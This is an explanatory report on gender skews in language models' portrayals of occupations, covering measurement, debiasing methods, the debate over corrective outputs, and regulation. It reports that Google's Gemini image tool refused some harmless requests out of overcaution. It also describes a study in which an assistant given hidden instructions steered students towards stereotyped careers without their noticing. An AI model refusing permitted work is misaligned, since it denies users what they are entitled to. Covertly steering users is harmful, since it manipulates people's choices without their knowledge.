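Word counts can also miss differences in what characters do. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), stories about men centred on plans, projects and careers, while stories about women centred on feelings and obligations to other people. According to the paper, the writing about women may even be better. A test of positive language could therefore rate the stories about women higher, even though they focus less on the characters' own plans and careers.

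*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) makes a similar point, that a story can portray older characters warmly while having someone else solve their problems. For occupations, an evaluator could check who makes the decisions in a story and whether the character's work affects the outcome.

These differences do not appear in every kind of text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by language models, and no systematic difference in length. This may be because a résumé has less room for feelings and life stories than a biography. Gadhia and colleagues found that gender gaps in variety and tone mostly disappeared in OLMo 3's stories when the model chose the gender itself. They did not test for particular stereotyped words, so their result does not contradict *More of the Same*, but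 it is a reason not to assume that every model has the same problem.

### When a lower score leaves the pattern in place

Researchers had met a version of this problem before chatbots existed. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods relied on a definition in which the bias of a word *w* is its projection onto the direction between "he" and "she":

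bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

One method altered already trained embeddings to make this value zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". The other trained new embeddings that kept most gender information in a single number, which users could leave out. Both greatly reduced the bias score.

But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing the link with "she" had barely changed the distances between neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg tested how much of the old pattern they could recover. They had software sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without giving it the words' original bias. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

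| Test | First method: before | First method: after | Second method: before | Second method: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting a word's original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Some of this has little to do with stereotypes, since the words most associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which belong together for good reason. That objection doesn't apply to the results for occupations. The correlation between a job's original bias and the number of male-associated words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 with one method, and from 0.820 to 0.792 with the other. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

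Later work found something similar inside language models. Yahia and colleagues copied internal values from base models into their post-trained versions, and vice versa, to test whether the copied values still affected the preference for stereotyped sentences. They had about as much effect as values copied within the same model, which suggests that post-training had kept the mechanism behind the preference.

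Researchers can recover associations that the model may not use in its answers, and removing these completely could do damage. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that training models to be less likely to represent race could increase their implicit bias, because a model that does not represent a sensitive concept is worse at detecting bias involving it. The paper tested race and proposes gender and occupations for future work. A model also needs the information that most nurses are women to answer a question about the labour market. The case for calling it biased is stronger when that information determines how it portrays a nurse whose gender the user did not specify.

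## Weighing the claim that more equal outputs correct inequality

Someone who defends a narrowed skew can accept all the measurements and still object to calling the skew "bias". If women are 3% of carpenters in the workforce and 12% of carpenters in a model's stories, the defender sees the higher share as a partial remedy for an unequal labour market.

The argument for this view is that labour statistics reflect past exclusion, so a model that copies them repeats the results of that exclusion to every reader. People who never come across a female carpenter may conclude that carpentry is not for women, and more equal outputs give them counterexamples. Copying the workforce is also not a neutral default, because a model that writes about a carpenter usually has to give the carpenter a gender.

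Barriere (2024) writes in *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them*, "We must not reproduce the inequalities observed throughout the world". He also points out that models' output ends up on the web, where developers collect training data, so skews in today's models can return in later ones.

Kirk and colleagues left open whether a model should reflect the labour market or correct for it. "Correct" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence for each is different:

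- The output corrects a distorted record of who does the work.
- It changes what people believe about the work.
- It changes who enters the job.

### Correcting a distorted record

In the earlier example, women were 20% of kiln inspectors, 15% of those in the model's training text and 35% of those in its stories. The first five points of the increase from 15% to 35% bring the stories up to women's actual share of the job, and the other 15 go beyond it. Anyone who calls those 15 points a correction has to argue that women would hold more of these jobs in a fair labour market.

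Online pictures underrepresent women relative to the workforce, as this claim requires. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had people label the faces in Google's image results. Across 685 occupations they could match to 2019 US figures, the average occupation was about 57.5% male in the pictures and 54% male in the workforce. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found a similar shortfall in 2013, with women making up about 45% of the people in the results for a job that was half female.

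Kay and colleagues found that image search results slightly exaggerated stereotypes and also showed too few women overall. These two errors added up in male-dominated jobs but roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones, so the pictures of female-dominated jobs already resembled the workforce. An image model that learned from them and added male nurses would have had little to correct.

For text, the answer depends on the source and the measure. OLMo 7B's training text linked 192 of 220 occupations more often with male words, but Guilbeault and colleagues found that occupations in Google News text were gender-neutral on average. A developer who says a model corrects its sources therefore needs to compare the model's outputs with those sources for each occupation.

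### Changing what people believe

Most of the experiments on this question used pictures from search engines, and their results may not apply to text from a language model.

Kay and colleagues asked Americans what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, the same participants saw eight pictures of people in each job, in which the researchers had set the share of women, and then answered again. The fitted equation was

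new estimate = 0.074 + 0.070 × (women's share of the pictures) + 0.803 × (earlier estimate)

The pictures thus had a weight of about 7%. For someone who first guessed 20%, the equation predicts a new estimate of 25% after seeing pictures with 20% women, 27% after pictures with 50% women, and 30% after pictures with only women. The rise to 25% is probably the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated exposure could add up, as theories about television predict, but they measured only the immediate effect.

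Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found a much larger effect for jobs that most Americans don't know: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wigmaker). Their 130 participants saw pictures of people in each job, either 90% men or half men and half women. Asked who was more likely to do the job, they chose a woman 58% of the time after the even set and 31% after the mostly male one.

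The two studies measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But familiarity with the jobs probably explains much of the contrast. People who had never heard of perukers had little except the pictures to judge by, whereas Kay and colleagues' participants already had fairly accurate ideas about the jobs. Users mostly ask language models about familiar jobs, for which the 7% weight is the better guide.

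Text may have less influence than pictures. In an experiment that 423 Americans completed, Guilbeault and colleagues had some participants search for pictures of occupations, others for news text about them, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men. Compared with the control group, the picture group's associations were 0.06 stronger, while the text group's were only 0.001 stronger, which was not a significant difference.

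This result is a reason not to assume that a model's stories reshape beliefs, but it does not show that they have no effect. The news text often left the worker's gender unstated, while a story about a plumber usually gives the plumber a name and a pronoun. The equivalence test also ruled out only text effects of 0.11 or more, so a smaller effect could exist.

### Experiments with text from language models

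*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with a writing assistant. 123 university students each read a short biography of a student and wrote that person a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some with Llama 3.3 70B under neutral instructions, and some with the same model under hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotyped jobs.

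The researchers recorded whether the person's gender makes up more than 60% of US workers in the suggested job. They also measured the share of sentences that were agentic, meaning that they described independence, goals or achievement.

| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans suggesting a stereotyped job | 45% | 39% | 71% |
| Agentic sentences about men | 75% | 68% | 72% |
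| Agentic sentences about women | 63% | 64% | 48% |

The biased assistant clearly affected what students wrote, and none of the 42 who used it reported noticing anything unusual. This supports the corrective view's claim that stereotyped output does harm, but there is much weaker support for its claim that fairer output does good. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping, but the difference between 45% and 39% is well within chance (*p* = 0.656). Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,000 students per group. The gap in agentic language shrank from 12 points to three with the neutral assistant, but mostly because the plans for men became less agentic.

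The neutral assistant also encouraged male-dominated jobs more than female-dominated ones. Students who used it suggested male-dominated jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. This treats the two genders alike and may widen the options people consider for women, but it doesn't encourage people to suggest female-dominated jobs, such as nursing, for men.

Hossain and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baumler and Daumé (2026), in which people wrote stereotyped stories even when a model suggested single words that went against stereotypes.

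*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that counter-stereotyped output can change stereotyped choices. Across four experiments, 782 people chose character traits for strangers from photographs of their faces, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Alone, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Advice that reinforced the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that went against them reversed it. Both effects also appeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short descriptions. Counter-stereotyped advice was more persuasive in this form than as a bare recommendation.

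In the first experiment, however, participants' choices reflected 37% of the bias in fully stereotyped advice but only 21% of the bias in fully counter-stereotyped advice. The difference came mainly from judgements of men, because participants accepted "male" traits for women more readily than "female" traits for men. If the same holds for jobs, readers will accept stories about female engineers more readily than stories about male nurses.

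These results concern character, not occupations. Participants could see the advice while they chose, so the results show that people follow such advice, but not that it changes what they believe afterward.

### Changing who enters a job

The evidence for this claim is indirect, because none of these experiments followed anyone into a real job. In the closest test, Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants saw the pictures and then made a hypothetical hiring choice between a male and a female applicant for each unfamiliar job. They chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing the evenly split set than after seeing the mostly male one.

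A statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of that difference to changed ideas about who typically does the job, with a range of 47% to 92%. The researchers randomised the pictures but not the ideas, so the link between people's ideas and their choices is less certain than the effect of the pictures. Real employers can also use applications, interviews and their own experience.

Lourenco and colleagues found that women expected to belong more in occupations they thought had more women. This correlation does not show that changing their estimates of how many women work in an occupation would change their sense of belonging. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) cites research in which role models who defied stereotypes increased people's motivation and confidence. A teacher or a well-known scientist may have that effect more easily than an invented engineer whom a reader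 encounters once.

Even if stories affect ambitions, who enters a job also depends on training, pay, working hours and whom employers hire. A very small effect on each reader could still matter if there are many readers, but showing that a model changes the labour market would require studies that follow people over years.

### The case for active repair

Some advocates of correction want more than equal treatment. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) use the term "algorithmic reparation" for the idea that algorithms should help repair the effects of past injustice. In stories about workers, this could mean showing more women than men in jobs that long excluded women.

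Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, describe a similar position, which they call substantive equality. Under it, a request for ten chief executives might produce ten women. They trace one argument for this position to earlier work on image generators, which suggested that temporarily showing more people from a group could draw attention to discrimination against it.

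Advocates can also point to the weak effect of pictures on beliefs. Readers have already seen years of skewed examples, so an even split in one source may barely change their expectations. But that weak effect also limits what repair could achieve. In Kay and colleagues' equation, even a set containing only women raised a 20% guess to just 30%.

Richter and colleagues mention two philosophical defences of affirmative action, which favours members of excluded groups in decisions such as hiring. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended it as compensation for exclusion, and Thomas Nagel as a contribution to the common good. Thomson's defence applies poorly to fiction, because inventing a female engineer does not compensate a woman whom an engineering firm once turned away. Nagel's applies better, but only if the stories improve readers' beliefs or opportunities, and the evidence for that has gaps. The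 usual complaint against affirmative action, that it denies a qualified applicant a job, does not apply to invented workers.

A temporary repair also requires someone to decide when the labour market, or public belief, has changed enough to end it, and a model's developer has no obvious authority to make that decision.

### Could a better picture mislead people?

A more equal picture can make discrimination harder to see. For example, according to figures in *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, men hold 86% of chief medical officer posts in US hospitals but made up only 53% of the chief medical officers in pictures by Google's image generator Imagen. A hospital that used such pictures in its brochures could appear to have solved a problem it still has. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* uses the phrase "diversity washing" for images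 of inclusion that do not match real proportions.

Defenders can reply that people's estimates depend far more on what they already believe than on a few pictures. That is true for familiar jobs, but it also weakens the defenders' case, because outputs with too little influence to mislead people about who holds a job probably have too little influence to correct their beliefs much.

A better reply distinguishes beliefs about who does a job from beliefs about who could do it. A reader might learn from a story that women make good carpenters while still knowing that few carpenters are women. This would be the ideal result for the corrective view, but the picture experiments do not show it. Kay and colleagues asked for the actual percentage of women, and Vlasceanu and Amodio asked who was more likely to do the job, so both measured beliefs about who does the work. For familiar jobs, pushing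 accurate estimates towards 50% makes them wrong.

Users may also object that they never asked for a correction. Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men and women in several groups, then showed them 11 pictures of ten people from one group, ranging from no women to all women. On average, the share they found appropriate was fairly close to their own estimate, but only 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated. About half kept the same majority but chose a different share, 5% thought the group was unbalanced but preferred an even split, and 12% wanted the picture to reverse the majority.

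Chief executives were a partial exception. Participants estimated that 80% were men but on average preferred pictures with about 66% men, and female and male participants wanted similar reductions. The most common choice (43%) was a male majority smaller than the one participants believed exists. Some of these answers may be memory errors, since many participants across the study missed their own earlier estimate by one step.

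Richter and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence of what people want from pictures, not of what is fair. They ask developers who depart from users' expectations to make their value judgements explicit. A notice that invented workers do not reflect employment figures would also partly address the worry about misleading people, but it would not help someone who later sees the picture without the notice.

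### Could correction create new stereotypes?

Overshoot can replace one expectation with another. When Vlasceanu and Amodio showed another group pictures with 70% women, participants came to see the unfamiliar jobs as women's work. In another study, participants were more likely to hire a woman after seeing such pictures than after seeing mostly male ones. Even sets with equal numbers of men and women had led participants to choose women more than half the time. Overshoot is a practical concern for language models too, since Chen and colleagues found that women were over 80% of characters in about a third of the occupations they tested.

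A surplus of female engineers in a model's stories could plausibly offset their shortage elsewhere, because readers already think of engineering as a male job. This argument doesn't justify a surplus of female receptionists, which matches what readers see elsewhere. It also fails for unfamiliar jobs, where there may be no older stereotype to offset.

Outputs that show more women can also bring in other stereotypes. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had Americans search for pictures of occupations and then estimate the average age of the people who do them. Participants who chose a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man for the same occupation. Participants picked the pictures themselves, so the difference may partly reflect their existing beliefs. But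 it fits the study's finding that online pictures show women as younger than men, while US census data show no clear age gap across the workforce.

The study found the same pattern in text. When GPT-4o mini wrote résumés for the same jobs, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them almost a year less experience. The researchers did not show these résumés to people, so they did not measure how readers would respond. But a model that generated equal numbers of women and men could still portray the women as junior in this way.

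Kay and colleagues noticed a cruder version in pictures, which they called the "sexy construction worker problem". Many pictures of women in that job were sexualised caricatures, so moving more of those pictures up the search results would have raised the number of women without showing them as builders. They take no position on whether designers should intervene, but one possible change they describe is showing more pictures in which women look professional or competent.

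### Is a milder stereotype more convincing?

A collection of stories with no female carpenters may look like a caricature, while one in which 12% of carpenters are women may look like a reasonable description of the world. On this argument, narrowing a skew makes the remaining skew more credible, and so more harmful than its size suggests.

Allan and colleagues tested something close to this. Some participants received advice with two stereotyped traits for each face, and others received one stereotyped trait and one neutral one. Participants adopted 37% of the bias in the stronger advice and 38% of the bias in the milder advice. The milder advice contained about half as much bias, so it had about half the total influence. The study found no sign that people trusted the advice more when it was less stereotyped.

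The argument also depends on readers recognising strong stereotypes and discounting them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, no student noticed anything odd about an assistant that steered women towards female-dominated jobs. Both experiments concern advice about individuals, so a test with whole collections of stories could turn out differently. For now, the evidence favours a smaller skew over a larger one.

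### Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature for creating pictures of people to its Gemini app, and suspended it about three weeks later. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War had received pictures of people from ethnic groups that the Nazi regime persecuted. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

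Raghavan describes two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". These included requests for a person of a specified ethnicity, such as a white veterinarian with a dog, and requests for people in a particular culture or historical period. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

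Google's account attributes the failure to applying the same adjustment to requests where the historical setting or the user had already determined who should appear. Raghavan still defended variety for open requests, such as a picture of football players or of someone walking a dog. Similarly, a story about an unnamed nurse leaves open who should appear, while one about the nurses at a particular hospital in 1944 may not. Google's account therefore supports a narrower lesson than the one critics sometimes draw from the incident, that correction does not work.

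Google's motive also limits how far the case applies. Richter and colleagues describe the company's approach as affirmative action, but Raghavan says Google wanted the feature to work well for users worldwide. He does not mention repairing inequality or the labour market. The incident is therefore good evidence of what happens when a developer adjusts outputs without regard to context, but it does little to show whether a deliberate, limited correction of occupational skews would help.

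### Can a model be both corrective and biased?

The same output can be both corrective and biased. It is corrective if it moves from a starting point towards some goal, and biased, in the sense used by Barriere and by Danks and London, if it departs from a chosen norm.

The table shows this for an occupation whose actual workforce is 20% female, with that workforce as the starting point and equal shares as the goal.

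| Women in the stories | Closer to equal shares than the workforce is? | Biased against a norm of equal shares? | Biased against a norm of accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Yes, towards men | No |
| 35% | Yes | Yes, towards men | Yes, towards women |
| 50% | Yes | No | Yes, towards women |
| 75% | Yes, by five points | Yes, towards women | Yes, towards women |

At 35%, the model is both corrective and biased under either norm. At 50%, it has fully corrected the skew for a reader who wants equality, but has introduced a bias for one who wants the outputs to match the workforce.

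A developer who claims that a model also corrects readers' beliefs needs an experiment to test this. Participants would read the model's stories and then say who could do a job described in them, who does it, and whether they would consider it themselves.

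## Deciding what distribution a model should produce for a given use

A novelist who asks a model about nurses wants one believable character, an economist wants a sample that resembles real nurses, and a recruiter wants a fair judgement of the people who applied. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the model will be used for before choosing a target distribution.

### Questions of fact and questions of fair treatment

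*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes descriptive tests of fairness, which are about what the world is like, from normative tests, which are about what someone ought to do. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", don't specify which of the two the model should describe. GPT-2's completions came from a test of this last kind, which helps explain why people could read them either as errors or as corrections.

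"Fairness through Difference Awareness" argues that researchers have too often treated any difference between groups as unfair. Of 37 earlier benchmarks, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group membership. The paper introduces eight sets of 2,000 questions each to test difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups when there is good reason to. The right answer names a group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the rest. The questions in one set ask which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020.

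Suppose a model names the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly names a group in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60. Its contextual awareness, the proportion of its distinctions that are correct and called for, is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness further. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither gender was.

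The normative questions depend on values that some readers will reject. One set is about whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or White Americans into an occupation, and "no additional effort" counts as wrong where Black Americans are underrepresented. Wang and colleagues accept that users may disagree and advise them to choose the sets that suit their purpose.

Newer models do better if they first decide whether group membership should matter to the question. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and it gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But giving models the correct first decision did not always improve their final answers. The study also used only multiple-choice questions about values, so it is weak evidence about how models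 write stories.

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on both factual accuracy and fair treatment, using 19 US statistics on subjects such as employment, crime and health. A factual question might ask which group has the highest crime rate. The matching question about individuals might describe a supermarket guard and four invented people, and ask who is least likely to have shoplifted. The four profiles differ only in age, gender and race, so the researchers wanted the models' choices to be spread evenly.

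They also proved that accuracy limits how even a set of answers can be. If a fraction *a* of answers to questions with *k* options is correct, the highest possible entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

With two options and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.47. With perfect accuracy it is zero.

Accuracy and evenness conflict only when someone demands both from the same questions. GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about gender correctly and scored 98 out of 100 for fairness on the gender questions about individuals. A developer doesn't have to compromise between the two by using a narrowed skew for every question.

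However, that fairness score is unsuitable for stories. A model that answers "male" to every question gets a perfect score because it treats the highest and lowest rates alike. A model that made every worker in every occupation a man would therefore score perfectly despite an extreme level shift.

### Targets for five uses

| Use | Defensible target | Is a narrowed skew a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question about the workforce | The published figure for a stated place and year | Yes, it is a wrong answer |
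| Simulated population for research | The shares in the population under study | Yes, unless the study is about a changed population |
| Story that leaves gender open | Equal shares by default, realistic shares if the user asks for them | Partly: it falls short of equality but is closer than the workforce |
| Career advice | The same suggestions for people who differ only in group | Yes, if the remaining gap is more than negligible |
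| Screening applicants | The same assessment for equally qualified people | Yes, and so is an overshoot |

Factual questions are the easiest case. If a user asks what share of registered nurses in the United States were women in 2019, the answer is 88.9%, and 80% is wrong even if it is an attempt at fairness. Errors may also come from missing knowledge. GPT-4o correctly answered only 55% of Huang and colleagues' factual questions about race, where guessing among four groups would get 25%.

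A simulated population should match the real one when a researcher uses it to draw conclusions about real people. Suppose an economist wants to know what percentage of nurses plan to leave their jobs, and the figure is 30% for women and 50% for men. If 88.9% of nurses are women, as in the real population, the overall figure is 32.2%. If a model makes only 80% of them women, it is 34%. This 1.8-point error is the 8.9-point error in women's share multiplied by the 20-point difference between women and men, so a narrowed skew matters little when women and men answer alike.

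A model that makes every nurse a woman causes a worse problem, because the sample then contains no men to study. Three of the four models in the persona audit by van der Linden and colleagues came close to giving everyone in the typical occupation the same gender. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the number of women and men in advance and stating each person's gender in the prompt, though the simulated men may still not answer as real men would.

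When a user asks for a story about a nurse, no fact determines the nurse's gender. Equal shares of men and women are a defensible default because an open request gives the model no reason to prefer either. Shares that match the real workforce become defensible when the user asks for a typical hospital or the setting requires them. A narrowed skew matches neither distribution. This shows only across many users' stories, so the distribution is more the developer's responsibility than the user's.

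The model can also let the user choose. Wang and colleagues give the example of translating the Turkish "o bir doktor", which does not state gender, as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Similarly, a writing assistant could ask what gender a character should be, although people who want a quick draft may find the question tiresome.

Career advice, unlike fiction, is given to a real person, so a model should make the same suggestions to two people with the same interests and qualifications. Equal shares of men and women within each occupation are the wrong target, since a service with mostly female users could recommend nursing mostly to women without treating anyone differently. A model that steers women towards nursing slightly more often than comparable men fails this standard, even if the real labour market steers them there more strongly.

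Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to suggest or fill in jobs for people described by gender, race, religion and sexuality. It suggested jobs including executive, software engineer and construction worker for a white man, and event planner, nurse and teacher for a white woman. For a Black trans woman, most of the listed jobs were in activism, social work or diversity programmes.

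That last pattern shows how an attempt at sensitivity can narrow someone's options. Human annotators found a stereotype connected with diversity in 40.4% of responses about Black people, compared with 13.9% when the prompt did not mention race. Only one annotator labelled each response, and the model is old, but it is easy to test newer models for the same fault. An adviser may still give people different information where it is relevant, such as telling a woman about a scholarship open only to women.

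For screening job applicants, the composition of the workforce is the wrong reference. If women were 30% of equally qualified applicants for carpentry jobs, a tool that selected women for 12% of those jobs could be unfair, and one that matched women's actual 3% share of carpenters would be worse. An evaluator should change only the applicant's name or stated group and see whether the assessment changes. Comparing selection rates across real applicants is a useful second test, because apparently neutral criteria can exclude one group.

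Corrections can go too far. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters whether a student should get a place on a law school course. All else equal, its probability of saying yes was 3 percentage points lower for Black students than for white students. When the researchers told it not to rely on race and had it reason first, the probability was 7 points higher for Black students. They note that such a preference may be desirable where a decision aims to repair past injustice and local law allows it. Without that purpose, the changes made the model's treatment of the two groups less equal.

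Putting statistics in a screening prompt is also risky. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o which gender had the highest rate of something and then asked it to pick an individual, it chose someone of that gender 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A recruiter who adds workforce figures as background could therefore influence the model's judgements of individual applicants, even though the figures don't describe them.

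### Asking for a distribution in the prompt

The easiest way to get a target distribution from a model is to ask for it. Ganguli and colleagues tried this with 60 occupations from the Winogender test. The model had to fill in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." They then correlated the probability of a female pronoun with women's share of each job in US statistics.

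Without further instructions, the correlation stayed near 0.5. In the largest models, it fell towards 0 when the prompt asked for an answer free of gender stereotypes and rose towards 1 when the prompt gave the percentages, such as a 90% chance of a female pronoun and 10% of a male one. Ganguli and colleagues did not say which result was better, since different contexts might call for different ideas of fairness.

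The experiment showed that a large model could follow opposite instructions, but a correlation such as Kendall's tau does not measure how severe the skew is. The score can be 0 when the model writes "he" and "she" equally often or when it mostly writes "they". Because the prompt supplied the percentages, a score near 1 does not show that the model had learned them in training.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured the severity and persistence of bias separately in *Bias after Prompting*. They asked four open models which of two workers a pronoun referred to in sentences from WinoBias, the test that de Vassimon Manela and colleagues used. An occupation's selection bias is the percentage of times the model chose it when the pronoun was male, minus the percentage when it was female. Severity is the average absolute value of this difference across 40 occupations. Persistence is the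 correlation between the occupations' selection biases and the model's biases before prompting.

The results for Llama 3 8B, whose average bias before prompting was 36.9%, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Question with a debiasing instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Request to reconsider the answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
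| 100 counter-stereotyped examples, weighted towards the most biased jobs | 15.1% | 0.91 |
| Neutral placeholders first, original words afterwards | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that *most* people in a job defy the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| Statement that *all* people in a job defy it | 18.1% | −0.62 |

The 100 examples cut the bias by almost half compared with the plain question, but their effect depended on the kind of sentence. When the sentence made clear which worker the pronoun referred to, the bias often changed direction, even for strongly stereotyped jobs such as carpenter. When the pronoun could refer to either worker, the bias shrank but kept its direction. The average alone does not show this difference. With the last two prompts, the model tended overall to favour women for stereotypically male jobs and men for stereotypically female ones.

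No prompt worked reliably across models. The placeholder method left the correlation at 0.88 or above in the other three models, and Falcon 40B's correlation was still 0.87 with a prompt stating that everyone defied the stereotype. These models are old, and a forced choice between two workers is unlike writing a story. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat the full measurement after changing a prompt, including the direction of each job's skew.

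### Why preference training misses the target

Developers with access to a model's weights can train it towards a chosen distribution. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. They trained four small models towards either the real shares of women and men or equal shares, for 39 occupations in the United States and Britain.

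One of the methods they compared was direct preference optimization, the kind of preference training used for OLMo. Its limitation is that it judges answers one at a time. No single story is 50% female, so choosing one story over another can't show a preference for an even split.

The mathematics makes this clearer. Preference training in effect gives each answer a score *r* and favours high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the only choice is between a woman and a man, the best solution is

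new odds of a woman = starting odds × exp((*r*<sub>F</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1 and a model that starts with an even split. If the woman's score is higher by 0.1, her share rises to 73%. If it is higher by 0.5, her share is 99.3%. With no penalty at all, any difference in scores sends the share to 0% or 100%. Equal scores do not produce equality either, because they leave the model at its starting split. A developer could hit 50% only by finding exactly the right difference in scores for each occupation.

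In the experiment, preference training towards equal shares had an average error of 50 percentage points in all four models, the largest possible, because every occupation went entirely to one gender. The formula does not fully explain this collapse, since training pairs that favour women as often as men should have left the split unchanged. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the method's tendency to settle on one best response, and suspect that the method pushes preferred and rejected answers too far apart.

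Their own method scores the whole distribution. Before answering, the model produces a special marker that stands for a woman or a man. Training adjusts the markers' probabilities to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, which Bas also measured. For a target of 50%, the divergence is 0.51 if the model produces 90% women and infinite if it produces only women. A second part of the training teaches the model to write text that agrees with the marker.

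The table gives the average error in percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B on US occupations. In the first two columns the model had to state a worker's gender, and in the last it wrote a "day in the life" story.

| Method | Target: real shares | Target: equal shares | Stories, target: equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.0 | 30.6 | 38 |
| Percentages in the prompt | 23.1 | 40.9 | 35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.7 | 5.1 | 37 |
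| Preference training | 17.7 | 50.0 | 36 |
| Training on the divergence | 8.6 | 6.1 | 38 |

Training on the divergence came closest to the real shares. When the target was equal shares, ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced set of examples did slightly better. Stating the percentages, which had worked for Ganguli and colleagues, made this much smaller model worse.

No method controlled gender in the stories. The new method left the error at 38 points, where it had started, and results were similar for the other three models. A developer who tested only direct questions about gender could think the problem was fixed when users' stories were as skewed as before.

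A simpler option is to have ordinary software draw the character's gender at random from the target distribution and add it to the request. The shares will then match the target as long as the model follows the request. The software needs a rule for when to leave a request unchanged, which Google's picture generator lacked in 2024. This method also doesn't make the descriptions of women and men more alike.

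### What American and European rules require

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. It called for truthful answers to factual questions and told developers not to deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The practices it objected to included "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts.

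For factual questions, the order implies the same target as the table of uses. For stories, its wording is relevant to how the skew was narrowed. A hidden target of equal shares would be hard to reconcile with that wording, while a target that the user can see or choose would be easier to defend. A shift that nobody planned, as OLMo's may have been, does not obviously count as intentional. The order applied to government purchases and set no rules for models sold to the public.

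The European Union regulates AI systems according to the risk their use creates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. Article 10 of the Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. The article does not prescribe equal shares or any other distribution.

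These duties do not yet apply to recruitment software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Under the new timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for this group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

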